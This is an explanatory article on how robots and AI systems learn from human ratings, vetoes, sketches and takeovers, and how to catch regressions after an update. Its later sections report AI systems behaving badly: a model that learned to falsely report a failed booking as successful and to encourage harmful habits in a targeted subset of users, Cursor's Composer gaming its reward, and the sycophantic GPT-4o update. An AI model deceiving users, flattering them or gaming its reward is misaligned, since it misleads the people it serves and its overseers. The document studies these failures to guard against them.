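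GUIDE also beat an improved version of TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. But that version learned only from occasional good-or-bad ratings, while GUIDE had continuous ratings and the game's reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much the continuous ratings contributed. The operator's hillside search may have no equivalent of the game's reward, since a drone that flies past a missing walker gets no signal that it has failed.

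How well the agents learned depended on who rated them. The 15 participants who scored best on tests such as mentally rotating shapes trained better agents than the group as a whole. GUIDE used the same delay for every rater, 2 seconds for bowling and 1 second for the other games. The researchers chose these delays by testing them on themselves. In the chasing game, people with faster reflexes tended to train better agents, probably because their ratings were matched more closely to the actions they meant to rate.

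The stand-in network is built on the assumption that a person always gives the same behavior the same rating, but the virtual dog experiment had already cast doubt on this. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reanalyzed the data from the 50 participants and found that nearly identical behavior often received very different ratings at different times. They attribute this to the participants' rising expectations. Lapses of attention could also explain the differences, though that explanation is less likely for the dog experiment, which varied only the dog's past behavior.

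Their solution was to compare only ratings given close together. Each group of ten consecutive ratings, covering 5 seconds, yields 45 pairs. In each pair, the behavior with the higher rating counts as preferred, unless the two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, in which case they tie. A model then gives every behavior a score *r* such that the probability of preferring A to B is:

P(A preferred to B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

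Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. This way, a rater can become stricter over ten minutes without contradicting herself, as long as her standard stays about the same over any 5-second period.

With the 15 best scorers, this method outperformed GUIDE in all three games after the rating stopped. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game, because comparing nearby ratings cannot fix careless ones. Ji and Chen got the best results by training a separate model for each person and having all 50 models vote on each pair. In the two harder games, agents trained on these votes beat agents trained on a detailed reward that experts had designed. But voting needs many people who have rated the same kind of work, and a drone usually has one operator.

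### Approvals and vetoes

Many supervisors already approve or reject a system's proposals as part of their job, so learning from these decisions adds no work. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes software that compares positions from GPS, a laser sensor and a motion sensor, and alerts a pilot if one seems unreliable. The pilot agrees or disagrees with the alert. Agreement gives the software a reward of +1, which makes a similar alert more likely next time, and disagreement gives it −1. Colored bars on the display show the pilot which alerts the software has learned to give.

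A veto does not record why the pilot rejected the alert. The alert may have been false, or correct but unwelcome during a landing. To limit the harm from confusing these cases, the design lets the software learn only when errors are moderate. If an error is large enough to threaten safety, the software always gives an alert, however many alerts the pilot has rejected.

The pilot may also fail to answer. The researchers checked their design with formal verification software and found a case in which the pilot did not respond and the aircraft kept using an unreliable sensor although a reliable one was available. The aircraft's software can now switch sensors by itself after 5 seconds without a response, if the error is within a safety threshold.

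Ganeriwala and colleagues tested the learning in a flight simulator, using a script in place of a real pilot. The script rewarded or penalized every decision, including decisions not to alert. A real pilot is unlikely to notice a missing alert, so if the software wrongly learns not to alert, it may get little feedback to correct it.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has used acceptances and rejections on a much larger scale. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, as C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported, Cursor released a version that had learned from these responses. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion,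 −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Showing a suggestion is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Like the ask-or-act rule, this weighs a possible benefit against the burden of interrupting someone. Unlike that rule, it doesn't require Cursor to estimate *p* explicitly. Cursor trains the model to earn more reward, and the model learns to withhold suggestions that programmers would probably reject.

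This kind of learning needs responses to the current version of the model, because responses to an older version reflect choices that the new one might not make. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects responses and trains again, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours at the time. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming similar use, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers benefited mainly by seeing fewer suggestions they didn't want.

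An acceptance shows that a programmer wanted the suggestion at that moment, but not that the code was correct. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor said in March 2026 that it trained Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks, on later signs, such as whether users kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied reply. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor could release a new version every five hours, after testing for regressions. In a comparison with real users, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The company also had to fix the reward when the model learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work.

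These gains took a huge amount of feedback. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and each Composer update used billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that such models process. In the earlier worked example, the drone's operator rejected 12 decisions in 100. A few such vetoes are not enough for this kind of training, so a system with one supervisor needs to learn more from each response.

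### Spoken and sketched instructions

An instruction conveys more than a veto because it describes what the system should do next. Knox and Stone point out that a spoken "yes" or "no" can serve as a rating. An instruction such as "go left of the tree" rules out most of a drone's options, though it doesn't specify how far left, how fast or at what height. Words are good for specifying a goal, but a sketch can be more precise for an exact movement, which is often hard to describe in words.

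*RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets people guide a robot arm by drawing a path on its camera image, marking a target point or giving a rough direction as text. Spoken directions would first have to be transcribed. A flat sketch does not specify depth, timing or gripper angle, so a small model first converts it into a complete draft movement. The researchers trained this model on 500 recordings of the arm in motion. For each stretch of a recording, they worked out which sketch or direction would have described the movement that followed, so nobody had to draw thousands of examples.

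The arm's main policy then refines the draft. Policies of this type generate a movement by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. RoboPrompt instead starts from the draft and adds some noise for the policy to remove. With no added noise, the arm follows the draft exactly, and with the maximum amount, it moves as it would have without the draft. The system begins with little noise and adds more each time it plans the next part of the movement, so the person's influence fades as the movement continues.

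In one test, the arm had to put a piece of bread into a pot or one of two toaster slots, and the person chose which. Across three policies, between 97% and 100% of instructions produced movement in the intended direction. Guidance also improved progress on the task, which for one policy rose from 46.5% to between 58% and 71%. But the arm still followed instructions much more reliably than it finished the task; for example, it can move where the person points and still drop the bread.

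This kind of guidance steers a single attempt without changing the policy, so the arm may make the same mistake next time and need the same sketch, much as Fang's drone would have to ask about smoke again on its next flight. To change the policy permanently, Zou and colleagues retrained it on an equal mix of successful guided attempts and the original training data. A bad attempt in the training data can do more harm than a mistaken sketch because it can affect every later attempt instead of just one.

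After two or three rounds of retraining, one policy's average success rate across three tasks rose by 15.5%, and human interventions fell from 2.86 to 1.60 per attempt. On the bread task alone, averaged over three policies, success rose by 21.3% and interventions fell from 2.60 to 0.47. In another task, the arm had to push a ball across a layout missing from its training data. It succeeded with people's guidance, and after training on the saved attempts, the policy needed less help.

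The interface was also easy to learn. After a five-minute introduction, six people who had never used it made about as much progress on the bread task as experienced users, though they had to intervene more often. Experienced users could anticipate and prevent failures, while beginners tended to correct them afterwards.

Zou and colleagues kept successful attempts only if they resembled expert demonstrations and did not take much longer. A guided arm may hesitate, open and close its gripper repeatedly or take a long detour before it finishes, and a policy trained on such attempts will copy these habits. After retraining on 20 successful attempts chosen this way, the arm did better on all three tasks than after retraining on 20 chosen at random. The random attempts also made its movements jerkier.

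## Learning from takeovers and corrections

An operator who sees the drone heading for a tree takes over the controls, steers clear and hands control back. She has no time to rate its flying or sketch a better path. A takeover gives the system more to learn from than a rating or a veto, because her actions show what to do and their timing shows when the system was going wrong. Learning methods differ in how much of this evidence they use and in how far they assume that her actions and timing were exactly right.

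### Why copying an expert breaks down

The obvious way to learn from an expert pilot is behavioral cloning, which means recording her flights and training a policy to choose whatever she chose in each situation. Its weakness is that the recordings contain only the situations she gets into. A good pilot keeps well clear of trees, so her flights include almost no examples of a drone drifting toward one. When a small error makes the policy drift, it enters a situation the recordings barely cover, so it is more likely to err again and drift further.

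Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Let *T* be the number of steps in the task, each with a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let *ε* be the copy's average chance per step of choosing a different action from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert visits. Then, on average:

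total cost of the copy ≤ total cost of the expert + *T*²*ε*

Suppose a flight has 100 steps and the copy differs from the expert on average once in a thousand steps, so *T* = 100 and *ε* = 0.001. The average added loss can be as high as 100² × 0.001 = 10, out of a possible 100. This happens if all the risk falls on the first step, because an average of 0.001 over 100 steps then allows a 10% chance of error on that step, and the error can ruin all 100 steps. If the risk is the same at every step and the first error ruins everything after it, the average loss is about 5. In both cases, doubling the length of the flight roughly quadruples the loss.

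Ross and colleagues' solution is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts with a policy copied from the expert's recordings. The copy then flies, and for every situation it reaches, the expert gives the action she would have chosen. The algorithm adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole set and repeats. The data now include the situations that the learner's own errors lead to. The new limit is:

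total cost of the learner ≤ total cost of the expert + *uTε* + a term that does not grow with *T*

Here *ε* is the error rate in situations that the learner reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately and finishes the task. With the same *T* and *ε*, and leaving out the last term, the added cost is at most 0.1 if *u* is 1. If each error takes about five costly steps to correct, *u* is 5 and the limit is 0.5. But if one error can ruin the whole flight, *u* is 100 and the limit is 10 again. DAgger's advantage therefore depends on errors being recoverable. For example, a drone can recover in a few steps from drifting off course, but not from hitting a tree.

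The guarantee has other conditions. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to *u* × *T*, and the result holds for the best policy in the series, which may not be the last. In its simplest form, the proof assumes unlimited data in each round. It also assumes a training loss with a single, bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks generally lack. An error rate of 0.001 may be harder to reach than before, because the learner has to match the expert in awkward situations as well as easy ones.

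DAgger is also a lot of work for the expert, who has to label every situation while the learner keeps control. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out that the expert does not experience the consequences of her labels, so she tends to react late and then overcorrect. She also spends time labeling situations that a good policy would never enter, and the drone may hit the tree while she is labeling. If she takes over only when she sees a need, she avoids most of this work, but the algorithm then has to infer what her takeovers mean.

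### One takeover, step by step

Suppose the drone begins to drift toward some trees 40 seconds into a one-minute flight. The operator takes over at 42 seconds and hands back control at 47. At each step, the log records the situation (camera images, position and speed), the action, and whether the operator or the autonomous system chose it.

| Time | In control | Actions in the log | What they suggest |
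|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40 seconds | Drone | Normal flight | Good enough |
| 40–42 seconds | Drone | The drift | Probably wrong |
| 42–47 seconds | Operator | Her recovery | What to do in trouble |
| 47–60 seconds | Drone | Normal flight | Good enough |

The log doesn't show when the drift began, so the algorithm has to infer it. The actions just before a takeover are suspect because takeovers, like ratings, come late. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023) found that their operator took an average of 2 seconds to react, or about 15 robot actions, so they treated the 15 actions before each takeover as suspect.

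A fixed window works less well when a problem develops slowly. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm during training. When they took over, the arm's latest action was typically about as good as its actions at other times, but its recent progress had stalled or reversed. Similarly, if the drone has been circling the same clearing for a minute, a 2-second window can't isolate the error.

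The absence of a takeover is weaker evidence than a takeover. If the operator was watching, it suggests that she found the drone's flying good enough to leave alone, though she might have flown differently. But if she was answering another drone's alert, she may have missed a drift that she would otherwise have corrected, and the algorithm will count it as approved.

Spencer and colleagues turn these inferences into a training rule. Their policy gives every available action a cost score and picks the action with the lowest score. Training tries to satisfy three conditions, using a threshold of 0:

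- an action that the expert let pass should score 0 or less
- an action just before a takeover should score more than 0
- the expert's own action should score less than every alternative in that situation

The penalty for breaking a condition is the size of the violation. If an action that the expert let continue scores 2, the penalty is 2. If an action just before a takeover scores −1, the penalty is 1. If the expert's own action scores 0.5 and the only alternative scores 0.2, the penalty is 0.3. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty over all the flights so far. The first two conditions depend only on when the expert stepped in, so they would work even if her only control were an emergency stop.

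HG-DAgger, an earlier method, learns only from the expert's actions during takeovers. This teaches a system how to recover, but doesn't discourage it from getting into situations that require a takeover. For example, a drone could learn to swerve away from trees exactly as the operator does, yet still keep flying toward them.

Spencer and colleagues compared the methods on a one-tenth-scale car learning a sharp right turn. After 1,680 steps of demonstrations, behavioral cloning had not learned to avoid collisions. HG-DAgger learned to avoid them with 223 steps of expert control and Expert Intervention Learning with 311, so the extra evidence Expert Intervention Learning uses did not save the expert any work in this test. It did make the driving smoother. On a measure of how sharply the steering changed, the human driver scored 0.0114, Expert Intervention Learning 0.0135 and HG-DAgger 0.0217.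 HG-DAgger's car weaved because most of its training data came from abrupt recoveries. In simulation, though, Expert Intervention Learning needed the least expert control.

The results also depended on how readily the expert stepped in and how consistently it judged situations. When the researchers varied how readily a simulated expert stepped in, the car learned best from one in the middle of the range, because an eager expert kept it out of situations it needed to learn about and a passive one gave it too little correction. In a racing game where an automated expert often judged similar-looking situations differently, both takeover methods learned quickly at first but then stopped improving.

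### Weighting the record across rounds of work

Liu and colleagues built a system called Sirius that learns from takeovers over repeated rounds. It starts with a policy trained to imitate a few demonstrations. The robot runs this policy while an operator watches and takes over when necessary. Meanwhile, a computer trains the next policy on all the data from earlier rounds. At the end of the round, the new policy replaces the old one, and the latest data join the training set.

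Sirius copies actions, as behavioral cloning does, but weights each action by the kind of step it comes from. The weight for each kind of step is its intended share of the training data divided by its actual share of the log. Takeovers always make up half of the training data, the steps just before them make up none, and demonstrations keep their actual share. The robot's other steps make up the rest. The invented log below shows the effect.

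| Kind of step | Share of the log | Share in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Takeover | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot control | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

In training, Sirius gives each takeover step about 11 times the weight of an ordinary robot step. It discards the suspect robot steps just before a takeover, because a method that only copies cannot learn from a bad example. Expert Intervention Learning instead uses those steps as examples of what to avoid.

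Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. It outperformed the best existing methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real robot. With the operator's help, the robot completed every task, and the share of steps that needed a takeover fell over three rounds. But a single operator supervised each task, so the results may partly reflect that person's skill and tolerance for risk.

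The researchers also tested which records to keep when storage is limited. In two simulated tasks, they kept only 500 attempts each, down from more than 3,000 in one and more than 1,600 in the other. Discarding the attempts with the fewest takeovers worked at least as well as keeping everything, and training converged twice as fast. The other four rules they tested, such as discarding the oldest attempts, all did worse than keeping everything. The attempts that needed help seem to have been the most useful. If so, a policy produces less of its most useful training data as it improves.

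### Learning from outcomes as well as people

A policy that copies people is unlikely to become much better than they are, and their corrections are often poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared their eight participants' actions with those of a fully trained reference policy. After an action taken during a takeover, the arm was on average 3.16 times as many steps from finishing as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations prepared in advance. About 30% of takeovers left the arm further from its goal. The person's action was better than the robot's own choice in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. The participants had operated robots remotely before, but steering with a small 3D controller and two camera views may have slowed them down.

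Recent systems therefore add reinforcement learning, so that the policy also learns from how each attempt ends. A typical reward is 1 for finishing the task and 0 for every other step. A second model, called a critic, estimates the value of each action by this rule:

value of an action = reward now + *γ* × value of the next situation

The discount *γ* is slightly less than 1, so success is worth less the longer it takes. If *γ* is 0.99, an action that leads to success 20 steps later is worth 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, and one that leads to success 40 steps later is worth about 0.67. If the operator's careful route takes 40 steps and the robot happens to find one that takes 20, the critic will assign a higher value to the robot's route. The robot's unaided successes and failures also become useful evidence, and the policy may come to outperform the operator.

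HIL-SERL, introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is the best-known system of this kind, and newer methods such as *ReF-HIL* (2026) use it as a baseline. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system learns. When a person takes over, their action replaces the policy's. Every step goes into one data store, and the steps under human control also go into a second store, which already holds some demonstrations. The system draws half of each training batch from each store, so the human-controlled steps still strongly influence training when takeovers become rare.

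HIL-SERL trains a separate policy for each task, starting with little more than a general image-recognition network, so it needs a lot of practice. It did well in the UniIntervene trials described earlier, but Zhao and colleagues gave it little practice given how difficult their tasks were. Two of the tasks required up to a minute of continuous control, and they allowed only 45 attempts at one and 90 at the other, including about 20 prepared in advance. HIL-SERL never succeeded at either task, and the operator had to control more than 90% of the steps.

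### Sixteen robots sharing one policy

A system can avoid this slow start by improving a policy that already works. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) began with a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They improved it on 16 two-armed robots at once. Four of the eight tasks involved restocking a grocery store. The other four, brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, typically took 3 to 5 minutes each.

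The policy and critic first trained on 652.5 hours of records. About half were expert demonstrations. The rest came from earlier policies' successes and failures and from sessions in which operators deliberately explored what could go wrong. The robots then started work, and operators took over when they judged that a robot needed correction. Each robot uploaded its finished attempts, and a central computer trained on an even mix of old and new data. After every 50 training steps it sent out a new policy, which the robots loaded between attempts. In one measured run, an attempt typically took 41 seconds to reach the central computer, and a new policy took 38 seconds to reach a robot.

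Because the data were so mixed, Wang and colleagues' critic learned the whole range of values for each position rather than a single average. If 30% of the recorded actions from a position almost always led to success and the rest almost always failed, an average of about 0.3 would make the position look poor, although a reliable way to succeed exists. The critic instead used a value near the top of the range, or a more cautious one when its estimates were widely scattered. On the long tasks, this raised the final score from 78% with a standard single-value critic to 91%.

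| Method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 84% | 68% | 76% |
| HG-DAgger | 96% | 73% | 85% |
| RECAP (reinforcement learning on the robots' own attempts) | 95% | 77% | 85% |
| Learning while Deploying, records only | 97% | 79% | 88% |
| Learning while Deploying, with live practice | 99% | 91% | 95% |

The live practice took four hours and totaled about 60 robot-hours, and HG-DAgger had about the same amount. Practice added 7 points to the overall average and 12 on the long tasks, where there was most room to improve. HG-DAgger did well on groceries but gained little on the long tasks, and it did slightly worse on tea than the policy it started from.

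The 95% is an average score that includes partial credit, not simply the share of tasks that the robots finished. For the long tasks, evaluators scored each stage separately and gave half marks for a stage that needed a retry or had small flaws. The average can therefore be high even when many attempts are imperfect. If a task had seven stages and each independently went right 90% of the time, all seven would go right in only 48% of attempts.

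Wang and colleagues do not report how often people took over, and they did not test the system without takeovers, so their results show that live practice helps but not how much of the benefit came from the operators. Because the robots share one policy, a bad correction on one could influence all 16 within minutes, and the researchers describe no test of a new policy before the robots load it.

### Choosing which corrections to follow

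If corrections mix good and bad, a system needs a way to tell which parts to follow. Zhao and colleagues' method, BEE, uses consistency to do this. For example, an operator plugging in a charger may always make the same adjustment at one joint of the robot's arm, while the other joints vary from one correction to the next. The consistent adjustment probably matters for the task, but the variation may not.

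BEE leaves a vision-language-action model unchanged and trains a small policy to adjust the movements it proposes. For each takeover, the system stores the model's proposal alongside the person's action. A correction model learns to predict how a person would change a given proposal and how much such changes vary at each joint. Reinforcement learning then looks for the most rewarding adjustment, subject to a limit on this quantity, averaged over the joints:

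(policy's action − predicted human action)² ÷ (spread of human corrections)²

Suppose an arm has two joints, with a spread of 0.1 at the first and 0.3 at the second. Moving the first joint 0.1 away from the predicted correction adds 1 to the sum, while moving the second by the same amount adds only 0.11. Dividing by the number of joints gives averages of 0.5 and about 0.06. Zhao and colleagues used a limit of 0.3 for phone charging, which would allow the second change but not the first. On the real arm, the most variable joint also had about three times the spread of the most consistent one.

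The experiments tested BEE on three real tasks and one simulated task, putting a bowl on a plate, and compared it with the unchanged starting model and two other ways of improving that model. DSRL learns from outcomes without human corrections, while RLT uses corrections but treats all parts of them alike. Each method had 90 attempts per real task and 45 in simulation, including any prepared in advance. The first four columns of figures show success rates after training, and the last two show the share of live training steps under human control.

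| Task | Starting model | DSRL | RLT | BEE | Human control, RLT | Human control, BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging a phone | 90% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100% | 22.5% | 12.2% |
| Hanging up a snack | 0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85% | 62.1% | 17.0% |
| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90% | 85.3% | 65.3% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 30% | 76.7% | 90% | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% | 49.0% | 30.5% |

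RLT is the more informative comparison, because DSRL had no access to the corrections. The gap partly reflects the small budget, since RLT reached 96.7% on phone charging with about three times as much live practice. The success rates for phone charging and cloth aligning cover only the final, delicate phase, not the whole task. People also controlled nearly two thirds of BEE's training steps on the cloth task.

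Other tests support the claim that the corrections needed interpreting. On phone charging, DAgger, which copied the operator's corrections directly, lowered success from the starting model's 90% to 63.3%. BEE with one overall limit instead of separate limits for each joint did just as well on phone charging but far worse on snack hanging.

Consistency suggests quality but does not guarantee it. If an operator always approaches the socket from an awkward angle, BEE will keep the policy close to that angle. Two good operators with different techniques could produce a wide spread of corrections, which would give the policy little guidance. Zhao and colleagues list studying multiple operators as future work, and note that the predicted spread is less reliable where there are few corrections.

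Q-OIL, Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, uses corrections mainly to suggest which actions the policy should explore. It adds a small bonus to the reward for every step under human control, so the policy is more likely to try similar actions. As takeovers become rarer, steps with the bonus make up less of the data, and what the policy learns depends more on the task's own reward. If the person's route was slow, the policy can still learn a faster one. Q-OIL also trains the policy to imitate the corrections directly, but gives this little weight.

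A simple bonus would create a new problem. Under the usual value rule, each action inherits value from what follows it. If a takeover step earns a bonus of 0.5 and *γ* is 0.99, the action just before it gains almost 0.5 as well. That action is often the mistake that made the operator step in, so the drone could learn to fly at trees because takeovers follow. Q-OIL prevents this by using two critics:

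task value = task reward + *γ* × task value of the next situation

optimistic value = task reward + bonus + *γ* × task value of the next situation

The policy follows the optimistic value, but that value estimates future returns using only the task critic, which never receives the bonus. The rescue therefore doesn't raise the value of drifting toward the trees. In simulation, Q-OIL's success was stable across a 50-fold range of bonus sizes. With a single critic, performance got worse as the bonus increased.

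On three tasks with a real arm, Q-OIL's success rate was 10–50% higher than other methods', with nearly 30% less human effort. One person supervised all of these runs. Q-OIL was also used to improve vision-language-action models on two harder tasks for a two-armed robot. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while with the best alternative it never did. People controlled 18.1% of the training steps with Q-OIL and 25.2% with the alternative. On pouring coffee beans from a test tube, the robot succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts with Q-OIL and 3 of 10 with the alternative, and people controlled 10.7% and 23.8% of the training steps, respectively. Ten attempts are too few to measure the size of that difference accurately.

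The study also casts doubt on some evidence from simulated supervisors, which researchers often use because real people are slow and expensive. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods by their results with four real people. A simulated supervisor that stepped in when progress stalled produced the same ranking, but one that reacted to single bad actions did not. Even the better simulation predicted individual takeovers poorly. It identified 61% of the moments when people were in control, but people were in control in only 17.5% of the moments it picked. An algorithm that relies on the exact timing of takeovers may therefore do better with simulated experts than with real ones.

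### Bystanders, workload and trust

In the physical trials, the robots handled objects or drove a model car under close supervision, and a failure usually meant a dropped snack or a spilled drink. None of the trials measured danger to bystanders. This omission is more serious for reinforcement learning because it learns partly from failures, which made up about a third of the records that Wang and colleagues used. They acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety. For Q-OIL, Teegavarapu and colleagues kept the single arm's movements inside a fixed box, which limits where the arm can do damage but does not protect someone who reaches in. A search drone has no such box and may also lack a clear reward to learn from.

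As in the earlier robot-arm trials, the share of steps under human control leaves out the time the operator spends watching and depends on when she chooses to step in. Zhao and colleagues' operator stepped in when the robot was about to fail and could not recover by itself, so the steps she left to the robot could include mistakes that it might still correct. Teegavarapu and colleagues' participants also stepped in when progress was too slow.

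None of these studies measured trust separately from takeovers. Liu and colleagues describe their weights as an approximation of human trust, reasoning that people step in when they doubt the robot. But a takeover is a change in reliance, and takeovers can become less frequent because the robot has improved or because the operator has become less watchful.

Suppose the drone drifts toward trees 20 times in its first week and the operator catches 18 of the drifts. After several updates it drifts 10 times in a week, but she has come to expect good flying and catches only 5. Takeovers have fallen by 72%, while drifts have fallen by half and uncorrected drifts have risen from 2 to 5. Expert Intervention Learning would treat the 5 uncorrected drifts as good enough in training, and Sirius would copy them as ordinary flying.

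## Checking an update before it takes control

If the next update learns from the drifts that the operator missed, the drone will drift more often. Engineers call it a regression when an update makes a system worse at something it did well before. This can happen even when the learning method works as designed, because the problem may be in the feedback or in how far the system generalizes from it.

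### How feedback makes a system worse

Experts are sometimes wrong, and tiredness makes this more likely. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) advises designers to consider how fatigue affects the amount and quality of people's feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers tend to give less feedback as training goes on, which may mean that they are tired or that the system has improved. Inconsistency is a better sign of fatigue. If the operator sees the same recorded alert at the start and end of a shift and answers it differently, one of her answers is wrong.

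Experts disagree even when they are rested. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) studied 11 intensive-care consultants from a Glasgow hospital who had each graded the severity of the same 60 cases. Their agreement was 0.383 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The researchers trained a model on each consultant's grades and ran all 11 models on 2,600 cases from another dataset. The average agreement between two models was only 0.255. A hospital system that learned from whoever was on duty could therefore change with the roster. Comparing how models trained on different experts answer the same case can reveal this fault.

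Correct feedback can still cause errors outside the situation it came from. After an expert dismisses a boulder, for example, the drone may start flying past people in pale jackets. These errors cluster around cases that resemble the corrected one, whereas forgetting affects less similar tasks that nobody gave feedback about. Training on this month's hillside searches changes the same network that learned to search beaches last year, and unless the training data include some beaches, nothing in the training preserves the older skill.

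Someone may also give false feedback on purpose. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists this as one reason users' ratings can mislead a system. One sign is a change in behavior that comes from a few accounts and disappears when engineers retrain without them. A drone with three known operators is less exposed to false feedback than a public chatbot, but each operator has far more influence over what it learns.

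A system that learns to please its raters is harder to catch, because its ratings go up. Williams and colleagues trained a language model over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model poorly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another task, only 2% of users would reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit. The model learned to identify these users from cues in the conversation and encouraged their habit, while giving everyone else normal advice.

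On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the manipulative models often scored no worse than before training. Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how often real people give such ratings. But it suggests watching for ratings that improve while a measure independent of the rater's opinion, such as whether the trip was really booked, stays level or gets worse.

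### OpenAI's April 2025 update

A real case followed within months. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The raters were ordinary users, and few were experts in what they were asking about, but their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gave the same kind of information as a drone operator's "good" and "bad" buttons.

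OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI reported no comparison with a version trained without the new signal, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

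Before the release, OpenAI's tests on fixed datasets generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their responses with those of other users. The users with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI decided to release the update based on the users' response.

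The A/B test was weak evidence on this point because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that has learned to win approval will do well on those. Of the checks OpenAI described, only the expert testing was both independent of users' ratings and sensitive to tone.

Accounts differ on how clear their warning was. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, the version that won the A/B tests brought users back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it anyway. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing.

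The release began on Thursday, April 24 and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

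OpenAI has since added a check for sycophancy to its release tests. It also committed to blocking a release over behavior problems, even if the only evidence is testers' judgment and the A/B results look good.

### A regression hidden by the average

OpenAI had no measure of the behavior that got worse. Engineers can also miss a regression in behavior they do measure, if they look only at the total. Suppose the operator has often corrected the drone for stopping needlessly over open ground, and an update raises its success at searching open ground from 90% to 95%. But the drone has learned to stop less readily in general, and its success at giving way to a rescue helicopter, which comes up in 2% of cases, falls from 99% to 90%.

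| Task | Cases | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching open ground | 9,800 | 980 | 490 |
| Giving way to a helicopter | 200 | 2 | 20 |
| All | 10,000 | 982 | 510 |

Overall success rises from 90.18% to 94.9%. If the drone had handled helicopters as well as before, the figure would have been 95.08%, so a tenfold increase in failures to give way, the more dangerous error, lowers the average by only 0.18 percentage points. The update removes 490 needless stops and adds 18 failures to give way. It therefore does more harm than good if one failure to give way is more than about 27 times as bad as a needless stop, as a collision with a crewed helicopter surely is.

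A larger random test doesn't help much. A thousand random cases would include about 20 with helicopters, and the new policy would get all 20 right about 12% of the time. Getting 100 helicopter cases by random sampling would take about 5,000 flights, so engineers need to collect or simulate the rare cases deliberately. With 100 helicopter cases, the old policy would fail about once and the new one about ten times. A rule that rejects any update with five or more failures would catch this regression nearly 98% of the time and would reject a policy as good as the old one less than 1% of the time.

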